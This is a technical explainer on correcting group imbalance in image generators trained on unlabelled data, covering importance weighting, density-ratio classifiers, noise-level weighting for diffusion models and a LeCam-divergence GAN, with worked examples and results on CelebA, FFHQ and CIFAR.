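# Rebalancing unlabelled image datasets so that generators represent under-represented groups

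## How a generator inherits the skew of its training images

An image generator is a neural network that produces new pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones. Its output resembles the collection both in what the pictures show and in how often each kind appears. If few of the training photographs show old people, few of the generated ones will. Rebalancing methods correct this, but the task is harder when the training images aren't labelled by group, as is usually the case.

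Here, a group is a set of images that share an attribute such as gender, skin tone or age, whether or not the attribute is labelled. Skew is the gap between the groups' actual shares of a dataset or a model's output and their target proportions, which are the shares someone wants them to have. The targets may be equal shares or the shares in some population, and the choice between them cannot be calculated.

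*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compares faces from eight text-to-image models with estimates of the world's population. In six of the eight, people aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80% of the faces. Four models drew too many men and two drew mostly women. This comparison can't show how much of the skew was already in the training images and how much the models added.

### What training optimises

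A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator receives an image, real or generated, and outputs $D$, the probability that the image is real. Training alternates between them: one update makes the discriminator's guesses more accurate, and the next changes the generator so that the discriminator gives its images higher scores. The objective is

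$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Kenfack, Arapov and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the Fairness of Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* that training should end when the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every image, because real and generated images have become indistinguishable.

At the ideal end point of adversarial training, the generator reproduces the group shares of its training images. For a given generator, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_G(x))$, where $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $p_G(x)$ are the densities of image $x$ among real and generated images. Suppose group B makes up 10% of the training images, but an otherwise perfect generator draws B only 5% of the time. The discriminator then rates a B image as real with probability 0.10/0.15, or about 0.67, and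 an image from the majority group A with probability 0.90/1.85, or about 0.49. Because B images score higher, the updates push the generator to draw more of them until B reaches 10%, even if the developers wanted a different share.

A diffusion model also reproduces the skew of its training images, but by a different mechanism. Training adds random noise of some strength to an image and adjusts the network to predict that noise, with squared error as the loss. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. Under squared error, the best guess at the clean image is an average of the training images, each weighted by how likely it is to have produced the noisy one. If nine in ten training images show group A and the rest show group B, then when the noise hides everything, that average is nine parts A and one part B. As the noise falls, the picture settles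 into one group or the other, and with an exact denoiser and exact steps, about one start in ten ends in B. Because these models fit the data distribution, we should expect them to replicate its bias, as *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) points out.

In both cases the quantity that training lowers is an average over the dataset. Choi, Grover and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, write it in a form that covers many kinds of generator:

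$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; \mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \ell(x_i, \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $T$ for the number of images and $\ell$ for the loss on one image. Every image counts once and groups appear nowhere in the formula.

### An example with 900 and 100 images

Take a collection of 900 images of group A and 100 of group B. Write $L_A$ and $L_B$ for the average loss within each group. The training loss is then

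$$\mathcal{L} = 0.9\,L_A + 0.1\,L_B.$$

This has two consequences. First, a network of limited size will tend to draw B less well, because a change that lowers $L_A$ by 0.1 is worth making, by this measure, even if it raises $L_B$ by 0.8. Kenfack and colleagues saw something like this in a GAN trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The GAN produced few dark-skinned faces, and most of those were of worse quality. Second, even a perfect generator would draw B only one time in ten, so more capacity does not fix how rarely B appears.

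If each image carries a group label, the repair for frequency is simple arithmetic. For equal shares, multiply the loss of each image by its group's target share divided by its actual share:

$$w_A = \frac{0.5}{0.9} = \frac{5}{9}, \qquad w_B = \frac{0.5}{0.1} = 5.$$

The 900 A images now have a total weight of 900 × 5/9 = 500, and the 100 B images have a total weight of 100 × 5 = 500. The weighted loss is $0.5\,L_A + 0.5\,L_B$, the same as the loss of a balanced collection. A target of 30% for B would give weights of 7/9 for A and 3 for B.

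These multipliers are importance weights, and Choi and colleagues state the identity behind them. If $p_{\text{bias}}$ is the distribution the images came from and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the wanted one, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{ref}}}[\ell(x, \theta)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{bias}}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{bias}}(x)}\,\ell(x, \theta)\right].$$

The fraction is a density ratio, which measures how much more likely an image is under the wanted distribution than under the skewed one. Weighting by it works only if every kind of wanted image has some chance of occurring in the skewed data, because no weight can restore a kind that is absent. The ratio reduces to 5/9 and 5 only if the mix of images within each group is already the wanted one. If all 100 images of B are studio portraits, a weight of 5 will yield more studio portraits but no other kinds of images of B.

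Instead of weighting the loss, one can change how often each image enters training. Draw each A image with probability 1/1800 and each B image with probability 1/200, so that either group supplies half the draws. The expected loss of a draw is

$$900 \cdot \tfrac{1}{1800}\,L_A + 100 \cdot \tfrac{1}{200}\,L_B = 0.5\,L_A + 0.5\,L_B,$$

the same as before. The expected gradient, the direction in which an update moves the parameters, is therefore also the same.

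Weighting and resampling have the same expectation and differ only in the noise around it. Training works on small batches, and a batch of 16 images drawn evenly from the collection contains no B images about 19% of the time (0.9 to the power of 16). Any B images that do appear each have a weight of 5. Resampling gives eight B images per batch on average, all with weight 1, so the updates are steadier. Choi and colleagues describe this extra variance as a possible problem with weighting, though they did not encounter it in their experiments, and suggest normalising the weights within each batch as a remedy. Neither technique adds information about B, because there are still only 100 B images to learn from.

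### Scores for quality and for balance

Evaluating a rebalanced generator requires one score for image quality and another for the proportion of images that show each group. Both scores depend on a pretrained network. Such a network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar images similar embeddings.

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares two sets of images through embeddings from a network called Inception. It summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of its embeddings and computes

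$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

A generator with equal shares can get a worse (higher) FID than a skewed one when both are measured against the original 900 and 100 images, even if each of its pictures is just as good, because its mix differs from that set's. Choi and colleagues are therefore interested in the distance to the reference distribution, which has the wanted mix, even for models that also trained on skewed data.

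For the shares themselves they define the fairness discrepancy:

$$f(p_{\text{ref}}, p_\theta) = \big\lVert \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[p(u \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[p(u \mid x)] \big\rVert_2 .$$

Here $u$ is the attribute, $p_\theta$ is the generator's distribution, and $p(u \mid x)$ comes from an attribute classifier, a network that estimates the probability that an image belongs to each group. The score is the distance between the average of these probabilities over reference images and their average over generated images. With a perfect classifier, a generator that produces 90% group A and 10% group B when the target is 50% each scores $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2}$, about 0.57. At 60% and 40% the score drops to 0.14, and a perfect match scores 0. Real classifiers make errors, which affect the score.

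### Carried over, and sometimes amplified

An early and much-discussed claim is that generators amplify the skew of their training data, rather than copying it as the argument so far predicts. *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (Tan, Shen and Zhou, 2020) compared faces generated by StyleGAN2, a GAN, with FFHQ, the collection of Flickr photographs it was trained on. Tan, Shen and Zhou used classifiers to count attributes in both sets and measured imbalance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed shares and equal shares, which is 0 for perfect balance and grows with skew. (Their "fairness discrepancy" is a different formula, which adds to this divergence a penalty for disturbing other attributes.) For all seven single attributes they tested, the generator's output was more unbalanced than its training data.

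The divergences are hard to picture, so the table converts six of them into the share of the rarer value, assuming natural logarithms.

| Attribute | Divergence, FFHQ | Divergence, StyleGAN2 | Implied share of rarer value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 0.191 | 0.246 | 20% → 16% |
| Age | 0.034 | 0.059 | 37% → 33% |
| Smiling | 0.002 | 0.040 | 47% → 36% |
| Gender | 0.000001 | 0.002 | 50% → 47% |
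| Black | 0.576 | 0.603 | 2.5% → 1.8% |
| Asian | 0.279 | 0.319 | 15% → 12% |

The results were worse for combinations of attributes. For age and eyeglasses together, the divergence rose from 0.299 to 0.408, and for age, eyeglasses and gender, it rose from 0.369 to 0.477. Chance is an unlikely explanation because Tan and colleagues evaluated 10,000 generated images, which gives a standard error of only about 0.13 percentage points for a share near 2%.

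This result concerns one GAN from 2020, and later work complicates it. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained a successor of the same generator on three collections of 12,000 faces each, with 20%, 50% and 80% Black faces and the rest white. Human annotators then judged 1,000 generated images per model. In every case the training share fell within the 95% confidence interval around the generated share, and the same held for FFHQ, so they concluded that GANs preserve the racial mix. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because with 1,000 images the interval around a 4% share extends more than a percentage point on either side, and a fall of the size that Tan and colleagues measured for Black faces would have gone unnoticed. The later study does rule out a large shift from training alone.

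Truncation shifts a GAN's output towards whichever group is the majority, and the shift can be large. This commonly used technique moves the generator's random input towards its average, which gives cleaner but less varied pictures. At a truncation level of 0.5, the share of Black faces from the FFHQ model fell from 4% to 0%. When the training collection had 80% Black faces, truncation increased their share of the output.

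Some of the apparent amplification may also come from the classifier used to measure it. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models and a GAN, BigGAN, without text prompts, then ran one classifier over both held-out real images and generated ones. For attributes with a fairly clean divide, such as eyeglasses, the average shift for the large diffusion model on CelebA was as low as 0.71 percentage points. For attributes that lie on a spectrum, such as smiling or looking young, the lowest figure was 3.25 points. Many faces fall close to the classifier's threshold on those attributes, so a slight change in the images moves many of them across it. Tan and colleagues found their biggest jump for smiling, and it seems fair to discount that row of the table. The eyeglasses row is harder to discount. BigGAN shifted attribute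 shares more than the large diffusion model did, despite similar image quality, so there may be a modest amplification specific to GANs. Kenfack and colleagues got skewed output even from balanced data.

For diffusion models, the evidence points mostly to sampling, when the trained model generates images, as the stage that changes the skew. Roos and colleagues varied only the sampling settings of trained models. With Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of portraits that matched the gender stereotype ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% depending on the number of denoising steps. On smaller datasets with a known skew, a single trained model produced images less skewed than its training data at some settings and more skewed at others.

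Guidance is the setting that matters most in everyday use. It is a push, added at each sampling step, towards the content the user asked for, and a number called the scale sets its strength. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, split the total skew at scale $w$ into two parts:

$$\underbrace{Q^{w} - T}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{(Q^{w} - Q^{w_{\text{ref}}})}_{\text{guidance}} + \underbrace{(Q^{w_{\text{ref}}} - T)}_{\text{model}},$$

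where $Q^w$ is a group's share in the output, $T$ its target share and $w_{\text{ref}}$ a baseline scale, which for an ordinary model means no guidance. Guidance aims at a distribution in which each image's likelihood is multiplied by $f^w$, with $f$ a measure of how well the image fits the prompt. Suppose the ratio of A to B is 9 to 1 before guidance and $f$ is 1.2 times higher for A images. At a scale of 5 the ratio grows by $1.2^5$, or about 2.5, and the share of B falls from 10% to roughly 4%. A slight preference in $f$ is enough.

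Apparent amplification can also have a cause outside the model. Seshadri and colleagues, whose work Roos and colleagues summarise, traced much of the gender gap between Stable Diffusion's output and its training data to the difference between the detailed captions used in training and the short, gender-neutral prompts used in tests, though some amplification remained. On balance, training reliably passes on the mix of groups in the data. Rebalancing addresses that mix, but does not by itself stop truncation or guidance from skewing the output again later.

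### Why nobody has recorded the groups

The weights of 5/9 and 5 are quick to compute once the images are labelled, but such labels seldom exist, partly because the datasets are so large. Maluleke and colleagues paid online workers to label faces by race in FFHQ, one of the most heavily used face datasets, and covered 1,000 of its 70,000 images. LAION-5B, the web dataset of captioned images behind Stable Diffusion, is vastly larger and has no explicit attribute labels.

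Even with money for labelling, it would be unclear what the labels should be. When Maluleke and colleagues asked workers to label 1,000 faces from FairFace, a dataset that already had race labels, the new labels matched the existing ones for 76% of the images, even after the researchers merged seven categories into Black, white and everyone else. Perceived race varies with the viewer's culture, and age and skin tone have no natural boundaries between groups.

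Privacy law is a further obstacle, at least in Europe. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. It does not list sex, age or skin tone, though a record of skin tone might well reveal origin. Photographs do not automatically fall under the ban, according to *Recital 51 UK GDPR*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, so the difficulty arises mainly when somebody adds a racial label to a picture.

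The EU's AI Act relaxes the limits on processing sensitive personal data for bias work. Article 10(5) originally let providers of "high-risk" AI systems process such data, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The permission now extends to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, which should include most image generators. It applies only where the processing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The holder must also share the data with no one and delete them once the bias is corrected. The extended permission does not oblige anyone to look for bias. The broader EU proposal on data and privacy was still going through the legislature in early July,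 according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If a method without labels corrects the skew well enough, the necessity test arguably removes the legal ground for collecting labels.

Methods without group labels must get the weights 5/9 and 5, or a substitute for them, from another source. A small unlabelled reference set can supply them if it has the desired mix of groups. If a filter caused the skew, the data from before filtering contain the original mix. Methods can also use rarity as a signal, assuming that images unlike most others tend to come from under-represented groups. Alternatively, developers can leave the data unchanged and steer the trained generator while it samples.

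## Matching a small balanced reference set

Suppose a developer has a large, skewed collection of photographs and can carefully gather a few thousand more so that each group appears in its target proportion. This reference set is probably too small to train a good generator, but the developer can compare it with the large collection to estimate which images in the large collection are too common and which are too rare.

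The case for this approach is mostly practical. Choi and colleagues point out that unlabelled datasets are cheap to obtain in many fields, and that some organisations, such as the World Bank and the genetics company 23andMe, already work to make their data representative, though they can't do so at a very large scale. (One article they cite has a headline about 23andMe's "problem" with ancestry reports for people of colour, so even careful collectors can miss groups.) The balance of a reference set comes from how the collector recruits people, so its images need no group labels. The large collection needs none either, because the method only has to know which collection each image came from.

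The collector must still choose the target mix, but nobody has to list the relevant attributes beforehand. A random sample of a population has roughly that population's mix of gender, age and skin tone, including combinations such as older dark-skinned women. The sample can also be fairly small if it is only used to set the shares. Among 500 randomly chosen people, the share of a group that makes up half the population has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Rare groups are harder to measure because a group with a 2% share would contribute around ten people.

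The simplest ways to use a reference set don't work well. Adding 100 balanced images to the earlier collection of 900 A images and 100 B images only raises B's share from 10% to about 14%. Training on the 100 balanced images alone would get the shares right but give the generator far too little to learn from. Choi and colleagues also tried a conditional generator. During training, it receives a tag showing which collection each image came from, and it then generates new images using the reference set's tag. This helped somewhat, but they suspect the tag was too weak a signal for the network to work out which feature of the images it stood for.

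### From a classifier to the weights

Their main method estimates the density ratio that serves as an image's importance weight. Both densities are unknown, but a classifier can supply their ratio. Train a network $c$ to tell reference images from the rest, so that $c(x)$ estimates the probability that $x$ is a reference image. For the best possible classifier, Bayes' rule gives

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{bias}}(x)} = \gamma\,\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{n_{\text{bias}}}{n_{\text{ref}}},$$

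where $n_{\text{bias}}$ and $n_{\text{ref}}$ are the numbers of images the classifier trains on from each collection. The fraction $c/(1-c)$ is the odds that the image is a reference image, and $\gamma$ removes the effect of one collection being larger.

Take the 900 A and 100 B images again and add a reference set of 50 A and 50 B images. Assume that the two collections differ only in their mix of groups. Backgrounds and lighting then give no clue to an image's origin, and the classifier can do no better than to recognise the group and output the fraction of that group's images that are in the reference set. For A that is 50 out of 950, or odds of 1 to 18. For B it is 50 out of 150, or odds of 1 to 2. Since $\gamma$ is 1000/100, or 10, the weights are

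$$w_A = 10 \cdot \tfrac{1}{18} = \tfrac{5}{9}, \qquad w_B = 10 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 5.$$

These are exactly the weights that group labels would have given, and nobody told the classifier that groups A and B exist.

The generator then trains on both collections, with a weight of 1 for each reference image and the estimated weight for every other image. In the example, A has a total weight of 900 × 5/9 + 50 = 550, and B's total is also 550.

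When one collection is ten times larger, a classifier can be right 91% of the time by always answering "large collection", and Choi and colleagues found that ordinary training led to this useless solution. They fixed this by giving the classifier equal numbers of images from both collections in every batch. That makes $\gamma$ equal to 1, and the ideal outputs become 0.36 for A and 0.83 for B, which correspond to odds of 5/9 and 5. They also recommend checking on held-out images that the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the images it rates at 0.8 are reference images. Most of their classifiers passed without correction.

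Another adjustment raises every weight to a power $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves the data unweighted, and $\alpha = 1$ applies the full correction. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the weights in the example become 0.75 and 2.24, and B's weighted share of the large collection is 25% instead of 50%.

A theorem by Choi and colleagues gives the ideal classifier's output under two conditions. Images within each group must have the same distribution in both collections, and no image can be one that both groups could produce. The ideal classifier then outputs $1/(\gamma b + 1)$ for every image of a group, where $b$ is the group's share of the large collection divided by its share of the reference set. The lowest possible loss can be calculated from these shares, so it can be used as a benchmark for a trained classifier.

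For a collection with a 90/10 split and a balanced reference set, the lowest possible classifier loss is 0.591, while guessing gives 0.693. The trained classifier's loss was 0.605, which is about 86% of the possible improvement over guessing. It achieved about 84% with an 80/20 split, but only about 53% when the skew involved gender and hair colour together. These results all come from the easiest case, in which the reference set was as large as the skewed one. A developer without labels couldn't compare a classifier with the lowest possible loss in this way without first estimating the groups' shares, for instance by labelling a few hundred images.

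The requirement that images within a group look alike in both collections seems to me the most fragile part of the approach, because the classifier picks up any difference between the collections. Suppose the reference set contains only studio portraits, while only one in ten images of each group in the large collection is a studio portrait. The ideal weights are then about 5.6 for each of the 90 studio portraits of A, 50 for each of the ten of B, and 0 for every other image. The groups balance perfectly, but 900 of the 1,000 images are no longer used.

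### What the CelebA experiments found

The published experiments avoid this problem by drawing both collections from the same dataset. Choi and colleagues used CelebA, which has 40 labelled attributes for every photograph. They used the labels to build collections with a known skew and to evaluate the results, but did not give them to the method. In two settings, the large collection was 90% or 80% women and the reference set was half women. A third setting combined gender with black hair. The reference set was 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% as large as the skewed collection, and the generator was a BigGAN.

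Um and Suh (2023), in *A Fair Generative Model Using LeCam Divergence*, rebuilt the 90/10 split with 67,507 skewed images, so even a "small" reference set, at 10% of that size, has about 6,750 faces.

The table gives the average reduction in fairness discrepancy over the four reference sizes. The unweighted generator was trained on both collections with all weights equal.

| Skew of the large collection | Reduction against the unweighted generator | Reduction against the conditional generator |
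|---|---|---|
| 90% women | 49.3% | 25.0% |
| 80% women | 23.9% | 12.2% |
| Gender and black hair | 32.5% | 4.4% |

Of 100 faces from the weighted generator, the attribute classifier classified 52 as women and 48 as men in the 90/10 setting, and 55 as women and 45 as men in the 80/20 setting. The unweighted generator's disadvantage varied with the size of the reference set, since the pooled data contain 86% women with the smallest set and 70% with the largest.

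The setting with two attributes is less demanding than it sounds because women already made up exactly half of the skewed collection. The imbalance was in hair colour, as only about 15% of the people had black hair. The weighted generator produced 43 faces with black hair out of 100. It balanced the combinations of gender and hair colour less well, producing 37 women and 20 men without black hair. These counts are rougher because the classifier that counted the four groups was right only about 88% of the time, against 98% for gender alone. Weighting barely beat the conditional generator, which fits the weaker performance of the density-ratio classifier in this setting.

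In a simpler test, Choi and colleagues used Shapes3D, a dataset of computer-drawn objects, and made 90% of the floors red and the rest blue. Weighting lowered the discrepancy from 0.468 to 0.002. Floor colour is easy to recognise and the images vary in only a few ways, so this shows that weighting works when the ratio is easy to estimate, which is harder to do for faces.

Training on the reference set alone failed in all of Choi and colleagues' experiments and gave no recognisable faces, but that finding doesn't carry over to other setups. Um and Suh trained a BigGAN on only the reference set, which was a quarter the size of the skewed set. The BigGAN's discrepancy was 0.093, not far from the 0.065 they measured for Choi and colleagues' method, though its pictures of men were somewhat worse.

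### Why the estimated weights collapse

The method needs the classifier's probabilities to be accurate, which is a stricter requirement than classifying correctly. Kim, Na and colleagues (2024) write in *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models from Biased Dataset* that the estimates get worse when the distributions are far apart or there are few samples. Rhodes and colleagues, whose earlier work they cite, call this the density-chasm problem.

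Distance matters because the training loss barely changes between large ratios. If the classifier gives a reference image a probability of 0.999, the odds are about 1,000 to 1, and at 0.999999 they are a million to 1. The loss differs by only about 0.001, so training barely favours either probability, even though the resulting weights differ a thousandfold.

With few reference images, the classifier can memorise them. A large network trained on 100 reference faces can recognise each one by some accidental detail, and rate those 100 near 1 and everything else near 0. It then classifies the training images perfectly, but almost every image in the large collection gets a weight close to 0. The generator in effect trains on the reference set alone, which weighting was meant to avoid.

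Kim and colleagues observed this with FFHQ faces. Their skewed collection had 40,000 images, 80% of them women, and the reference set had 5,000. The correct ratio is 0.625 for women and 2.5 for men, so no image should have a weight near 0. Yet the classifier gave more than 75% of the skewed collection weights below 0.01.

The damage also affects the generators. Kim and colleagues applied Choi and colleagues' weighting to a GAN on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, with 10,000 skewed images and 500 reference images. Its FID against the balanced data was 260, compared with 42 for a GAN trained on all the images without weights. Even with 5,000 reference images, the weighted GAN did worse, at 50 compared with 34. These datasets are much smaller than the CelebA ones, which probably explains much of the difference from the original results.

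### A ratio for every noise level

Diffusion models offer a way around the problem, because their training already adds noise to the images. Noise blurs the differences between two distributions until they nearly coincide, and each reference image can yield any number of noisy versions. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier on noisy images. Let $x_0$ be a clean image, $x_t$ its noisy version at noise level $t$, and $p^t_{\text{bias}}$ and $p^t_{\text{ref}}$ the distributions of noisy images from the two sources. The classifier $d(x_t, t)$ receives the noise level along with the image, and its odds give a separate ratio for each level:

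$$w^t(x_t) = \frac{p^t_{\text{ref}}(x_t)}{p^t_{\text{bias}}(x_t)} = \frac{d(x_t,t)}{1-d(x_t,t)}.$$

They tested the idea on points in a plane, where the true ratio is known. The points form two round clusters, centred at $(-2,-2)$ and $(2,2)$. The skewed distribution puts 90% of its points in the first cluster, and the balanced one puts half in each. The classifier was overconfident without noise but improved quickly as noise increased. Summed over all noise levels, the squared error of the changing ratio was 39.1% of the error from using the noise-free estimate throughout.

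Putting these ratios into training takes some algebra. A diffusion model can be described by its score, the gradient $\nabla \log p^t(x_t)$, which points in the direction in which noisy images become more probable. Predicting the noise in an image amounts to predicting this score, up to a known factor. Ideally, the network's score $s_\theta$ would match that of the balanced distribution, which means minimising

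$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SM}}(\theta; p_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^T \mathbb{E}_{p^t_{\text{ref}}(x_t)}\Big[\lambda(t)\,\big\lVert s_\theta(x_t,t) - \nabla \log p^t_{\text{ref}}(x_t)\big\rVert^2\Big]\,dt,$$

where $\lambda(t)$ sets how much each noise level counts. The trouble is that reference images are scarce and the balanced score is unknown.

Importance weighting deals with the scarcity. The average over $p^t_{\text{ref}}$ equals an average over $p^t_{\text{bias}}$ in which each noisy image has the weight $w^t(x_t)$. For the unknown score, take the logarithm of the ratio and differentiate:

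$$\nabla \log p^t_{\text{ref}}(x_t) = \nabla \log p^t_{\text{bias}}(x_t) + \nabla \log w^t(x_t).$$

The last term is a correction that the classifier supplies. The skewed score is unknown as well, but ordinary diffusion training already has a substitute for it: $\nabla \log p(x_t \mid x_0)$, which depends only on the noise added to a particular image, and whose average over all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$ is the skewed score. Combining these pieces gives the training objective

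$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TIW}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^T \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{bias}}(x_0)}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(x_t\mid x_0)}\Big[\lambda(t)\,w^t(x_t)\,\big\lVert s_\theta(x_t,t) - \nabla \log p(x_t\mid x_0) - \nabla \log w^t(x_t)\big\rVert^2\Big]\,dt.$$

Kim and colleagues prove that $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TIW}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SM}}(\theta; p_{\text{ref}}) + C$, where $C$ doesn't depend on $\theta$. The proof expands the squares in both losses. The terms without $s_\theta$ are constants, and the terms in $\lVert s_\theta \rVert^2$ are the same in both losses, which leaves the products of $s_\theta$ with the targets. The weight depends only on $x_t$, so it stays fixed when averaging over the clean images behind $x_t$, and this averaging turns the substitute into the skewed score. Adding the correction then gives the balanced score. So if the ratio is exact, the best network is the one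 that training on unlimited balanced data would give.

Multiplied by the variance of the noise, the correction equals the best guess at the clean image under the balanced mix minus the best guess under the skewed mix. When noise hides the image completely, the correction shifts the best guess from nine parts A and one part B to equal parts.

The same reasoning explains why changing the weights alone does not help here. A fixed weight depends on the clean image, so it changes how much each candidate counts in the average that the model learns to predict for a noisy image. The new weight depends on the noisy image and is the same for all its candidates, so it changes how much an error there matters but not the prediction that training aims for. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 500 reference images, the noise-dependent weights alone gave an FID of 13.27, slightly worse than the 12.99 of an unweighted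 model. The correction alone reached 11.62 and both together 11.51, so the correction accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

In practice, Kim and colleagues also train on the reference images. They treat the data as a half-and-half mixture of the two sources, so the ratio becomes $2d(x_t,t)$, which can never exceed 2. This rules out extreme weights. Each training batch takes 0.34 seconds, about 30% longer than the 0.26 seconds needed with fixed weights. Generating images takes no extra time because the classifier is no longer needed. Adding the correction during sampling instead, to a model trained without it, took almost three times as long and gave a worse FID of 12.15 at its best setting.

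Most of the published results are FID scores against a balanced dataset, which are only indirect evidence of balance.

| Skewed collection | Reference images | Reference set only | Both sets, unweighted | Fixed weights | Ratio at every noise level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uneven classes | 500 | 16.47 | 12.99 | 15.79 | 11.51 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven classes | 5,000 | 5.19 | 7.35 | 4.28 | 4.06 |
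| CIFAR-100, uneven classes | 500 | 21.27 | 15.20 | 20.44 | 14.46 |
| FFHQ, 90% women | 500 | 12.69 | 8.59 | 11.68 | 8.06 |
| FFHQ, 90% women | 5,000 | 6.22 | 5.75 | 5.60 | 4.83 |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The method of Kim and colleagues scores best in every row. With 500 reference images, though, its lead over pooling the data is modest. At that size, fixed weights do worse than pooling and barely better than the reference set alone, as we would expect if the weights had collapsed.

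Kim and colleagues also counted groups for CelebA. This time they left the dataset's skew in place and used a reference set of 8,140 images, 5% of the dataset's size. The target is 25% for each group. The last column shows the result of applying the fairness discrepancy formula to the shares.

| | Women, other hair | Men, other hair | Women, black hair | Men, black hair | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
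| CelebA itself | 46.5% | 29.6% | 11.5% | 12.4% | 0.29 |
| Trained on CelebA, unweighted | 42.8% | 30.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% | 0.25 |
| Fixed weights | 34.6% | 29.7% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 0.15 |
| Ratio at every noise level | 31.0% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 21.1% | 0.09 |
| Reference set only | 28.0% | 29.8% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 0.08 |

The new method removed well over half of the discrepancy and clearly beat fixed weights. But a diffusion model trained on the 8,140 reference images alone was about as balanced. Adding the other 160,000 images improved the FID from 2.82 to 2.40. Training on the reference set alone is therefore a serious alternative for anyone who can collect several thousand balanced faces, at least for diffusion models at 64 × 64 pixels. It is not a good option with only 500 reference images, since the CIFAR-10 model trained on so few produced many identical pictures.

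Kim and colleagues also tried the method on Stable Diffusion, which drew only women for the prompt "nurse". After fine-tuning with about 50 reference images, it could draw male nurses. They show sample pictures but no counts, so we can tell that the method runs on a large model, but not how well it balances the model's output.

### A second discriminator instead of weights

Um and Suh avoid the density ratio between the two collections altogether. Their GAN has two discriminators. One compares generated images with the skewed collection, as usual, and mostly teaches the generator to draw realistic pictures. The other compares generated images with the reference set and pushes the generator towards its mix. The generator minimises

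$$(1-\lambda)\,D_f(P_{\text{bias}}\,\Vert\,P_G) + \lambda\,\mu\,D_\Delta(P_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,P_G),$$

where $P_G$ is the distribution of generated images, $D_f$ is the distance that ordinary GAN training reduces, $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims and $\mu$ scales the second. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to $\lambda(t)$ above.) The second distance is the LeCam divergence:

$$D_\Delta(P_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,P_G) = \sum_x \frac{(P_{\text{ref}}(x)-P_G(x))^2}{P_{\text{ref}}(x)+P_G(x)}.$$

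Um and Suh chose this measure because earlier work had found that GANs regularised with it cope well with little data. A plausible reason is that its signals are bounded. The ideal second discriminator outputs

$$\mu\,\frac{P_{\text{ref}}(x)-P_G(x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(x)+P_G(x)},$$

which always lies between $-\mu$ and $\mu$, whereas a density ratio has no upper limit. For a generator that draws 90% A and 10% B against a balanced reference set, the output is about $-0.29\mu$ for A images and $0.67\mu$ for B images, so the generator gains by drawing more B.

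For any $\lambda$ below 1, the best generator under this objective is a compromise between the skewed collection and the reference set, even with unlimited data, whereas ideal importance weights target the balanced mix itself. If both distances were LeCam divergences with equal weight, the best generator in the 900/100 example would produce about 28% B. The strength of the correction therefore needs tuning, and tuning it for balance requires measuring each group's share of the generated images.

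Um and Suh compared their method with Choi and colleagues' on the 90/10 CelebA split, shrinking the reference set to 1% of the size of the skewed set, or about 675 faces. The table lists the fairness discrepancy, which is about 0.57 for a 90/10 output.

| Reference set, relative to skewed set | 25% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets, unweighted | 0.495 | 0.554 | 0.559 | 0.566 | 0.576 |
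| Reference set only | 0.093 | 0.115 | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.455 |
| Choi and colleagues | 0.065 | 0.104 | 0.126 | 0.237 | 0.344 |
| Um and Suh | 0.037 | 0.039 | 0.118 | 0.129 | 0.146 |

With a 5% reference set, the last three rows are practically tied. Below that, Choi and colleagues' importance weighting loses much of its effect, and at 1% it leaves roughly a 74/26 split, compared with about 60/40 for the LeCam method. The weighted generator still produced more balanced shares than the unweighted one at every size.

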